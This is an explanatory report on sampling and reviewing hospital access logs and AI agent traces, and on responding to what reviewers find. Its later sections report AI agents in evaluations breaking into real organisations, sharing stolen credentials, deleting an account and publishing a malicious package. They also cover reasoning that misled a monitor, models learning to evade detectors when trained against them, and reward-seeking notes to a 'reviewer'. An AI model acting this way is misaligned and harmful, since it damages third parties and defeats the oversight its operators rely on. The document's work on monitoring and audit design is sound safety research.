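Tax authorities face the same choice, and they have better data on it. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records of random audits by the US Internal Revenue Service from 2006 to 2014. Auditors had examined these returns almost line by line, so the researchers could simulate what auditors would have found if the returns had been chosen in other ways. Each method could pick 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and it also had to produce an estimate of how much tax people underreported overall.

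| Selection | Tax recovered | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that recovered almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Mixed | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

The mixed method grouped returns by predicted risk and drew more often from the riskier groups, but every return had some chance of selection. To estimate the total, it weighted each audited return by one divided by its chance of selection, so a return with a 1-in-100 chance counted as 100 returns. Mixing cost little or no revenue compared with pure targeting (the difference was within the margin of error) and removed nearly all the systematic error, but individual estimates varied about twice as much as with random selection.

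Hospitals can't expect random checks to find as much. Nearly half of the random tax audits recovered something, whereas random checks of a hospital log might find one violation in 10,000 accesses. If Vanderbilt moved ten of its 50 daily checks from alerts to random unflagged accesses, the chance of catching the employee with ten alerts would fall from 68% to 60%. The chance of catching the employee who looked up a former partner 100 times would rise from zero to about 0.5%.

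The ten checks would be more useful if they were drawn from accesses that have no recorded explanation. Vanderbilt would have about 11,500 of these a day if they made up 6% of accesses, as they did at Michigan. Checking ten of them a day would catch the former partner about 8% of the time, provided none of those 100 accesses had a recorded explanation. That chance is still low, but it is 16 times higher for the same number of checks.

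Pinterest uses a similar compromise to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Every day it draws a random sample in which riskier and more widely viewed items are more likely to appear, then reweights the results to correct for the uneven selection (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Samples chosen using risk scores contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples chosen by views alone. In a simulation, less accurate scores made the estimates noisier, but the estimates stayed correct on average. A hospital could therefore pick its sample using imperfect suspicion scores and, with the same reweighting, still estimate the rate of violations correctly on average.

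### The audit game

The choice of checks can also affect what employees do. If a hospital always investigated the most serious types of alert first and never reached the rest, an employee who knew this could safely commit less serious violations. Yan, Li and colleagues therefore proposed randomising the order in which a hospital works through its types of alert and limiting the time spent on each. *Audit Games* (2013) had already modelled a hospital that commits to an audit policy and an employee who learns it and responds. Hospitals should assume that employees know the policy, just as engineers assume that attackers know how an encryption method works.

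Yan and colleagues built their 2019 model on this idea and tested it with Vanderbilt's logs. The model has an auditor and one would-be snooper. The auditor, who can do 50 audits a day in the main simulation, announces the probability of auditing each type of alert. The snooper sees these probabilities and chooses which type to trigger. The snooper gains points and the auditor loses points if a violation goes unaudited, but if it is audited, the snooper loses a larger number of points.

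A snooper who gains G if nobody audits the access and loses L if somebody does can expect (1 − θ)G − θL, where θ is the probability of an audit. Snooping stops being worthwhile when this reaches zero:

θ = G ÷ (G + L)

The paper's payoffs and average alert counts give the following thresholds.

| What employee and patient share | Gain | Penalty | Audit probability needed | Alerts a day | Audits a day |
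|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 400 | 2,000 | 16.7% | 197 | 33 |
| Department | 400 | 2,250 | 15.1% | 29 | 4 |
| Neighborhood | 450 | 2,500 | 15.3% | 140 | 21 |
| Address | 600 | 2,500 | 19.4% | 11 | 2 |
| Surname and neighborhood | 650 | 3,000 | 17.8% | 25 | 5 |
| Surname and address | 700 | 5,000 | 12.3% | 15 | 2 |
| Surname, address and neighborhood | 800 | 6,000 | 11.8% | 43 | 5 |

Deterring the snooper from triggering any of the seven types of alert would take about 72 audits a day, or 16% of all alerts. With only 50 audits a day, the auditor's best policy makes all seven types equally attractive to the snooper, who can still expect to gain about 140 points from a violation.

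A hospital shouldn't treat 72 audits a day as a staffing target, because an expert set the model's payoffs and nobody measured what employees think they gain from snooping or how much they fear being caught. If employees took the penalties half as seriously, the hospital would need about 125 audits a day. The model also assumes that officers recognise every violation they audit. If they recognised only three quarters, the hospital would need 96 audits a day instead of 72.

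The assumptions about the snooper are even less realistic. The model's snooper is perfectly rational and knows the audit probabilities, but an employee curious about a neighbor probably doesn't work out the expected penalty. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that assuming perfect rationality could cause unexpected losses in practice. The model also covers only violations that trigger an alert, so more audits in it would not deter an employee who looks up a former partner without triggering one. Its most useful result is that a hospital might deter a rational snooper by auditing about a sixth of its alerts, as long as the snooper can't predict which ones.

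### Adding warnings

In the same model, the hospital can also show a warning, much like a break-the-glass screen, when someone requests a record. At the end of the day, it decides which accesses to audit. Warnings let the hospital make better use of an audit budget that is too small.

For example, with 50 audits a day in total, the hospital can audit about 11% of the surname alerts, but it needs to audit 16.7% to make a rational snooper give up. So it warns a random 65% or so of the employees who trigger these alerts and audits only accesses that went ahead after a warning. The chance of an audit after a warning is then 11 ÷ 65, or roughly the 16.7% needed. The other 35% see no warning and face no audit.

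The snooper's expected gain is the same as without warnings, because a 35% chance of gaining 400 points is worth about 140 points. But the hospital is better off because most attempted violations never happen. With the lowest assumed penalty for unnecessary warnings, warnings reduced the auditor's expected loss by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70.

The weakness is that a snooper who sees no warning knows the access is safe, and so could cancel after each warning and try again until none appeared. Yan and colleagues respond that cancelling and returning is suspicious, and they reserve 1% or 5% of the budget for investigating repeated requests. This works only if the hospital logs cancelled requests and someone looks at them.

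Warnings also deter people who have good reasons to open a record. In the simulation, 18.6% of legitimate users give up when they see a warning, a rate based on Vanderbilt's logs. The auditor loses between 1 and 10 points each time this happens, compared with at least 400 for a missed violation. The penalty for deterring a legitimate user may be far too low if a doctor who gives up then treats a patient without seeing the record. Even a 10-point penalty reduced the benefit of warnings from 47% to 36% with 50 audits a day.

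### Estimating what review misses

A hospital that normally checks only alerts can check random unflagged entries, plant test cases or compare two detectors to estimate how many violations it misses.

Of these methods, only a random sample of unflagged entries can reveal a kind of misconduct nobody has thought of, provided the reviewer recognises it. The drawback is that the sample must be large, about 60,000 accesses for every three violations in the earlier Vanderbilt example.

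Testing with planted cases takes far less work. A hospital could ask employees to open the records of invented patients who share their surname or address, then count how many of these accesses lead to an investigation. If 15 of 20 accesses led to one, estimated recall on such cases would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51% to 91%. But the test gives little information about recall on cases unlike the planted ones.

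*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. Wu built a detector for a working agent system that sometimes turned internal errors into believable but false reports, such as an analysis of a "platform crisis" based on an error page. The detector caught all six known failure patterns but none of four new ones. If Wu had tested it only on the known patterns, its recall would have appeared to be 100%. Its true recall on new patterns could still be as high as 53%, because only four were tested. Wu also found that 16 of 24 past incidents had left nothing in the output that such a detector could read.

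Human readers did better on new failures. In Wu's earlier study of the same system, a person reading the output as an ordinary user found about 70% of the failures that raised no effective alarm, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. The study covers only one system and few incidents, but it is a good reason to let reviewers read some entries without a checklist.

The third method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals and estimates how many cases went undetected. Suppose a company's fixed rules find 40 confirmed cases of agent misbehavior in a month, and an LLM judge, working separately, finds 30. Twelve cases are on both lists, so the judge found 30% of the cases that the rules found. If it also found 30% of all cases, there were 30 ÷ 0.3, or 100, in total. The two detectors together found 58 different cases, so they missed about 42.

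This works only if a case found by one detector is no more likely to be found by the other. In practice, both tend to find the conspicuous cases. Suppose that of 100 real cases, 50 are conspicuous and 50 are subtle. The rules catch 60% of the conspicuous cases and 20% of the subtle ones, and the judge catches 50% and 10%. The rules still find 40 cases and the judge 30, but both find about 16 of the same cases instead of 12, so the estimated total falls to 75. The company would think it had missed about 21 cases when it had missed 46.

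The estimate is therefore usually too low, and using two judges based on the same model would probably lower it further. It might be better to pair an automated judge with complaints from people affected by the agent's work, although complaints, too, are more likely to involve visible damage. Unless reviewers first remove false flags from both lists, the overlap will look too small and the estimate will be too high.

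### What zero findings mean

If reviewers check n random entries and find no misbehavior, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when a drug trial records no cases of a side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n entries are clean is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

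A hospital that checked ten random unflagged accesses on each of 250 working days and found no violations could conclude that fewer than 0.12% of unflagged accesses were improper. At Vanderbilt's volume, that would still allow up to about 230 improper accesses a day. The earlier example assumed only about ten unflagged violations a day, so these checks would quite likely find none of them all year.

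Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. About 300 clean trials can rule out a harm rate of 1%, but ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common harms but very weak evidence about rare ones. For rare harms, improving the test's ability to provoke and recognise them is more efficient than adding trials of the same kind.

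A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes about drug trials. If a reviewer recognises only half of the violations in the sample, the upper limit on the violation rate doubles to 6/n. OpenAI recorded no top-level alerts in tens of millions of runs, which shows that such alerts are very rare but doesn't limit how often its agents might scheme without triggering one.

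Organisations sometimes leave out the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers, and notes that 0% with no denominator may not mean zero events, because the figure may have been rounded. Wu was more careful when the detector raised no flags in 12 days of live use, and reported its precision as undefined because there were no flags to judge.

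### Choosing which agent traces people read

An LLM judge may be able to read every agent trace, but people can't. If a company's agents make 500 runs a day and its staff can read only 25 traces, the company has to choose which 25. A sensible first step is to group the runs by what the agent had permission to do and whether anyone could undo those actions.

| What the agent could do | Runs a day | Traces people read | Review rate |
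|---|---|---|---|
| Delete data permanently or send it outside the company | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Read passwords or customer data | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Change only code that the company can restore | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |

The company should group traces by what the agent could do, not by what it says it did. Reading every trace in the first group won't restore deleted data, but it helps the company decide quickly whether to withdraw the permission. The company could also check those actions before they run.

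Reviewers will rarely find misbehavior in the six traces from the last group. The company still reads them because it may be wrong about which runs are risky, just as the selection rules that Zhang and colleagues tested skipped some of the revealing actions.

To estimate the total number of bad runs, the company has to weight its findings. Suppose that in 20 working days its staff find six bad runs in the second group and one in the third. Each bad run found in the second group represents ten runs, and the one in the third represents about 67, so the estimate is 127 bad runs out of 9,800, or 1.3%. The unweighted share would be 7 of 300, or 2.3%. The estimate is very rough because more than half of it comes from a single run.

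Results also need to be separated by group when reviewers find no misbehavior. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers also apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, using the size of each subgroup. If a company read 3,000 traces and found no misbehavior, but only 60 came from agents that could delete data, the upper limit on the misbehavior rate for those agents would be 5%, not 0.1%.

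### Copies fail together

Repeated runs of one agent on one task give much less information than the same number of runs on different tasks. Researchers measure this with the intraclass correlation, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes as the share of variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between repeats of the same task. When the correlation is 1, every repeat of a task gives the same result, so a second run adds no information.

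In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the correlation was 0.78 for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models on 87 tasks. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found lower values, 0.39 to 0.46, for repeated runs under the same conditions after removing differences between tasks. Survey statisticians convert such a correlation (ρ) into an effective sample size:

effective size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

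Here n is the number of traces and m is the number from each task. If reviewers read 100 traces, ten from each of ten tasks, the traces provide about as much information as 12 independent traces if the correlation is 0.78, and about 22 if it is 0.39. If the reviewers found no misbehavior, the upper limit on its rate would be between 13% and 22%, instead of the 3% that the rule of three gives for 100 independent traces. These correlations are for success at tasks, and the correlation for misbehavior could be higher or lower.

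Reviewers should therefore spread their sample over as many combinations of model version and task as they can. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) treats each pair of model and task as the basic unit when it calculates uncertainty. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) also separates traces by the software that runs the model, since the same model can behave differently with different tools and instructions. That study dropped groups with fewer than ten traces, which suits research on typical behavior. An operator looking for misbehavior should keep these small groups, because a new model version or an unusual task starts out as one.

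Reading one trace per task isn't always enough, though. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports that of the 24 tasks the agent passed at least once in five runs, it passed only 12 in all five. Misbehavior could be similarly intermittent, so one clean trace doesn't show that the agent always behaves well on that task. As a reasonable compromise, reviewers can start with one trace from each combination and, if they find misbehavior, read more runs of the same version on similar tasks.

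### When the judge is unsure

If an LLM judge reads every trace first, operators can have people review the ones where its verdicts are least certain. A person is more likely to change the outcome on those than on traces where the agent obviously did nothing wrong. For example, the judge may be unable to tell whether a coding agent needed the credentials file it opened, but an engineer on the project would know.

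But people who see only uncertain verdicts will miss the judge's confident mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this approach on language models that answered financial questions. When people could review 20% of the answers and started with the visibly uncertain ones, they caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, while reviewing a random 20% would have caught about 20%. Methods that use the model's internal activity did better, at 26% to 40%, but an operator that rents its judge from another company usually can't use them.

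Human reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of traces that the judge rated clean with high confidence. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) used a sound design for checking its own LLM judges. It sampled separately from each kind of verdict, took extra cases of the rare kinds and hid the judge's verdict from raters. Hiding the verdict matters because a tired reviewer who sees "clean" may simply agree.

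The checked sample can also correct the judge's overall count. Dobi and colleagues use a formula that medical researchers developed for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

If a judge flags 3% of runs, catches all misbehavior and wrongly flags 2.5% of honest runs, as in Ghosh's experiment, then about 0.5% of runs contain misbehavior. If the false-flag rate were 1%, that share would be about 2%, and if it were 3%, the share would be zero. Ghosh's data are consistent with both rates. When misbehavior is rare, the operator needs to know the false-flag rate very precisely, and should measure it on its own traces. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a way to combine a judge's verdicts with a small set of human labels, and reports the largest gains over existing methods when labels are scarce.

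Some traces will be undecidable, in the sense used in *Auditable Agents*, for both the judge and the person because the log lacks a necessary detail. An operator should count these traces separately. If 30 of 300 sampled traces are undecidable and three of the rest are bad, the share of bad traces in the sample could be from 1% to 11%, and reading more traces from the same log won't narrow that range.

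## What should happen after a reviewer finds something?

Operators of AI agents should usually stop a flagged agent before investigating, whereas hospitals normally investigate a flagged access before restricting anyone. Suspending a nurse who opened a coworker's record could leave patients without care. Pausing an agent usually only delays its work, and an agent that has read a password file may use the password seconds later.

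### From flag to closure in a hospital

The privacy officer first looks for a treatment reason. In the nurse's case, that means checking appointments, orders and the staffing roster for that evening. Most cases turn out to be innocent, as 70% did at Rochester.

If the records don't explain the access, the officer interviews the nurse and the nurse's manager. The manager may know about a shift swap that never reached the roster. The nurse can say whether anyone else learned what was in the record, which the access log can't show. Some companies treat suspicious accounts similarly. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on corporate security, describes revoking a user's access until security staff restore it, possibly after interviewing the user and their manager.

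The hospital then decides whether it has to report the access as a breach. US law presumes that it does, unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the hospital has to consider at least how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether that person actually viewed it, and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. Good-faith mistakes within someone's job, such as opening the wrong patient's chart, can be exempt, but looking up a coworker out of curiosity is not.

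The hospital must tell the patient about a reportable breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovery. It must also tell the health department within the same period if the breach affects 500 or more people, or once a year if it affects fewer. A breach legally counts as discovered when the hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence, so failing to review the log doesn't necessarily postpone the deadline.

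Sixty days is a legal limit, and there is little evidence on how long hospital investigations take. The Boston officers needed interviews and phone calls, which suggests that a disputed case can easily take days.

There is also little evidence on whether hospitals apply sanctions consistently. US law requires them to have a sanctions policy, apply it and document the result, but it doesn't set the penalties. A first violation might therefore lead to dismissal at one hospital and to retraining or just an emailed warning at another. One hospital tested emailed warnings in a trial. In interviews about clinics in South Africa's Eastern Cape, one participant said managers call in the person responsible and stress confidentiality, while another said such people go before a disciplinary committee (*Barriers and facilitators to maintaining confidentiality for HIV and AIDS patients*). These breaches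 were discovered through complaints rather than access logs, and the different responses may reflect how serious each case was.

Before closing the case, the hospital should correct whatever allowed the access and search the rest of the employee's log. The Florida hospital skipped that search when it fired the registration employee, so it missed his scheme. Innocent cases can lead to corrections too. If the nurse was covering a shift, the hospital could feed shift swaps into its monitoring software so that the next swap doesn't raise a flag.

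### Containing an agent

For agents, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, sets out an incident procedure that begins with isolating the agent. Adapted to the coding agent that read a credentials file, it would go roughly like this:

1. Save the trace, the conversation history, any stored memory and a copy of the sandbox before something overwrites them.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing connections and freeze its waiting tasks. Stop other runs that have the same instructions or shared the same credentials.
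3. Restore changed files from backup and replace the exposed keys. Data that has left the company can't be recalled.
4. Tell the people whose data or systems the agent touched, and regulators where the law requires it.
5. Find the cause, change the permissions, instructions or training, and turn the incident into a test for later versions.

The first two steps, stopping the agent and saving its memory, should happen almost together. The agent can continue acting while the operator copies files, but an operator that shuts everything down without saving the memory may never learn why the agent acted.

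Software can do some of this without waiting for a person. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that uses rules to check for an incident after each of the agent's steps. When a rule matches, the agent follows instructions to stop the harm and restore a safe state, then ends its original task. The agent also helps write a new rule that checks later plans for the same problem. This should work well for accidents, but it is a weaker safeguard against an agent that deliberately works around restrictions, because the same agent carries out the repair.

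### What a delay costs

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows how much can happen between an alert and a decision. OpenAI says its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They had used Artifactory, a store of software packages, as a message board to exchange credentials and techniques.

On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found the message board, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. The leaders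 responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of agents helping one another.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation came on July 19, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems.

| Time on July 19 (UTC) | Event | Time since alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Security tool raises an alert | – |
| 14:43 | Agents have stolen access tokens and read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
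| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of the machine beneath their container | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 h 45 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs | 5 h 34 min |

Responders deleted the new administrator account more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

OpenAI has since set a target for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. For the most severe alerts, the system pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together the targets allow about an hour. If the July 19 alert had counted as severe and the pause had worked, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03, before any of the agents' later steps in the table.

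But even 30 minutes can be too slow to stop an agent. On July 11, agents uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server returned internal configuration data, and by 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, the server's credentials were on the message board. A person notified exactly at the 30-minute target would have found out a minute too late.

Once the credentials were on the board, stopping the run that stole them would not have contained the damage. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI is building tools to halt every run of a given evaluation or type of agent at once, and is working on stopping evaluations automatically when nobody answers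 a page.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the June 27 alert reached people in time and they let the run continue. The rule to pause when in doubt therefore seems at least as important as the better monitor. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time in an evaluation, though it could be expensive for an agent that runs a payment system.

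The detailed timeline comes from OpenAI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the outside investigation, did not try to confirm the claims in OpenAI's report. It also believes that redactions removed important information from its own account.

### A search through old traces

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own logs, and this time after-the-fact review uncovered misbehavior that nobody had suspected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a fictional target and retrieving hidden text. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

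Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next. It notified two of the organisations on July 27 and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on July 30. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic responded within days, but the earliest incident dated from April, so the misbehavior had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

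Before that, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six bad ones.

Some of the damage was irreversible. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The registry's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 deleted a user account at a real company.

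The first search also missed some runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One contained a fourth break-in, from January. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, takes this as evidence that an audit's credibility is limited by how much it covers.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and selected 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but finding all four is compatible with a search that catches only 47% of such incidents (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like before it ran the search.

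Raftari also describes a similar case at Google. During an evaluation in May, Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations, using a guessed password in one case and credentials exposed online in the other two. Google said that the model stopped each time and that the organisations were notified. It reportedly didn't disclose the incidents publicly at first because it judged that the organisations had not been damaged. A US hospital couldn't rely on that judgment alone. It would have to show a low probability that the information had been compromised, which a lack of harm to the patient doesn't establish.

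### Questioning and replaying the agent

Anthropic first said that the models in its incidents had mostly believed they were in a simulation, and that the fault was closer to an operational one. A month later it had changed its mind, and it now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

The investigators questioned the models, as a privacy officer would interview a nurse. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of samples that it had authorization to access the real company's system. When asked who had granted that authorization and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. These interviews are useful, but the answers depend too much on how the questions are asked to establish why an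 agent acted.

Investigators can also do something with an agent that no hospital can do with a nurse. They can return to the moment before the act, change one fact and see what happens. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7 at points where it was attacking the company:

| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
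| A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that access was forbidden made a large difference, whereas evidence that the target was real made almost none. The practical fix is therefore to state what the agent may access. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false.

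Mythos 5 was more worrying because clearer signs that it was on the real internet didn't meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the incident, the model's written reasoning misled the monitor into treating the environment as simulated, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

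Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though. In the incident with an internal research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model's reasoning hadn't mentioned the harm. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate any trace that either run flags.

Both companies found that impossible tasks had contributed to the incidents. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm that each task has a solution. It has also turned the incidents into tests. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated tester was trying to provoke the behavior, so the rates in ordinary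 use should be much lower, but the newer models still have the problem. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training.

### Why training against a reviewer can backfire

After a reviewer finds misbehavior, developers can train the model not to repeat it by lowering its score whenever a monitor flags it. Because the score depends on the flag, the model could learn either to behave well or only to look as if it does.

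Suppose a task is impossible to complete honestly. Honest failure scores 0, cheating scores 1, and a flag costs 2 points. If the monitor flags cheating with probability p, the expected score for cheating is

1 − 2p

When the model cheats openly and p is 95%, cheating scores −0.9, so honesty scores higher. But if the model happens to cheat in a way that the monitor flags only 10% of the time, cheating scores 0.8, and training will reinforce that way of cheating. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training strengthens whatever scored well. With a larger penalty, honesty outscores cheating at lower values of p, but the reward for avoiding the flag also increases.

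This explains why Baker and colleagues' model kept cheating but stopped writing down its intent when they trained it against a monitor that read its reasoning. To keep the reasoning informative, they proposed training only against monitors that see the model's outputs and not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this isn't always enough, because a model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start producing safe-looking reasoning as well. Safe-looking reasoning also makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training rewards both. The paper describes two changes to training that reduce the problem.

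Detectors that read a model's internal activity don't remove the risk either. *The Obfuscation Atlas* trained models against such a detector on coding tasks where they could cheat by writing the tests' expected answers into their code. Some models stayed honest, and others learned to evade the detector.

But training against a detector doesn't always ruin later monitoring. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained three open models against internal detectors that the researchers kept updating during training. Afterwards, newly fitted detectors worked nearly as well as on the original models, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. This result may not hold for a frontier agent on unfamiliar tasks, because the largest model had only 14 billion parameters and the test examples came from the same distribution as the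 ones used to fit the detectors.

Developers may also be able to repair the damage. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. The total can be split in two:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

X is the task, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property a monitor looks for, such as whether the agent cheated. The left side measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. The first term on the right is the part about Y, and the second is everything else. Training raises the total, but in principle it could do so by raising only the second term. In the extreme case, the reasoning would just repeat the output, which a reviewer can already read.

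The method has worked well so far. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied an objective of this kind to three test models whose reasoning had become less informative, and recovered most or all of what monitors had lost. It also helped monitors predict unsafe behavior in models without such damage. The hazard Baker and colleagues found is therefore real but avoidable.

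### Keeping some detectors out of training

A developer that trains an agent against all of its detectors can no longer tell whether fewer flags mean better behavior. This is a reason to keep some detectors out of training, just as teachers keep exam questions out of practice material.

Suppose a model cheats in 4% of runs and a detector catches 90% of the cheating, leaving undetected cheating in 0.4% of runs. Training against the detector then cuts cheating to 1% of runs, but the detector now catches only 20% of it. Undetected cheating doubles to 0.8% of runs, even though total cheating has fallen. The developer would see detected cheating fall from 3.6% of runs to 0.2% and might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared. A second detector not used in training could reveal the mistake if it relied on different signs from the first.

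Reserving detectors means the developer gives up a useful training signal. It may know about misbehavior that a reserved detector finds and still be unable to penalise it directly. It also has to build and maintain more detectors, and the reserved ones can gradually lose their independence. For example, if a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the best behaved or the best at avoiding flags.

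Developers can act on many findings without penalizing the flagged behavior, by fixing the task that rewarded cheating or returning to an earlier version of the model. Anthropic did both in 2026. In February, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was addressing notes to a "reviewer" on tasks that didn't mention one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating or being broken, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

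These methods depend on people taking the flags seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. It also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's reasoning in some runs, so a policy against training on reasoning needs technical checks too.

Anthropic added a detector of sandbox escapes to its riskier training tasks and modified it to avoid rewarding evasion. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of reasoning during training and its use of reward models that discourage misbehavior. A reasonable approach would be to train against detectors that check the agent's actions, keep at least one detector that reads its reasoning out of training, and regularly test that detector with planted cases. These tests would have to continue for each new model, because training on outputs alone can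 also make reasoning less informative.

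## Does reviewing access logs deter hospital staff?

Most employees who get a warning right after snooping stop, at least with that patient's record (specific deterrence). There is far less evidence that reviewing logs deters employees who haven't been caught (general deterrence).

Deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, assumes that people weigh what they would gain by breaking a rule against the punishment they might face. Kuo, Talley and Cheng (2019), in *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, list three aspects of punishment: certainty (how likely it is), severity (how harsh it is) and celerity (how soon it follows the act). Researchers rarely study celerity, and the audit game based on Vanderbilt's logs, in which a rational snooper gives up once the chance of an audit reaches about one in six, also left it out.

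The certainty of punishment seems to deter people more than its severity, so harsh penalties may not make up for rare checks. Kuo and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis by the criminologist Travis Pratt and colleagues, which found a larger effect for certainty than for severity, especially for white-collar offences such as fraud and tax violations. Snooping at work is probably more like these offences than like burglary. An employee who thinks nobody reads the log has little reason to worry about even a harsh penalty.

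### A trial of warning emails

The best evidence on hospital staff comes from a trial at a large academic medical center, described in a short paper, *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Between January and July 2018, the center's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the record of a patient they weren't treating and had no permission to see. The center emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and told the other 225 nothing. It disciplined all the offenders, but only after the trial was over.

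| | Emailed the same night | Told nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Repeat accesses | 4 | 326 |
| Repeat accesses to the same patient's record | 4 | 313 |
| Average improper accesses, including the first | 1.02 | 2.45 |

*The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, includes a sample of the email. It names the patient and the date, tells the employee that the privacy office is investigating a possible breach, and asks for answers to a set of questions within five days. Employees who received it had good reason to think they had been caught. The official penalties were the same for both groups, so the result fits the idea that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the penalty.

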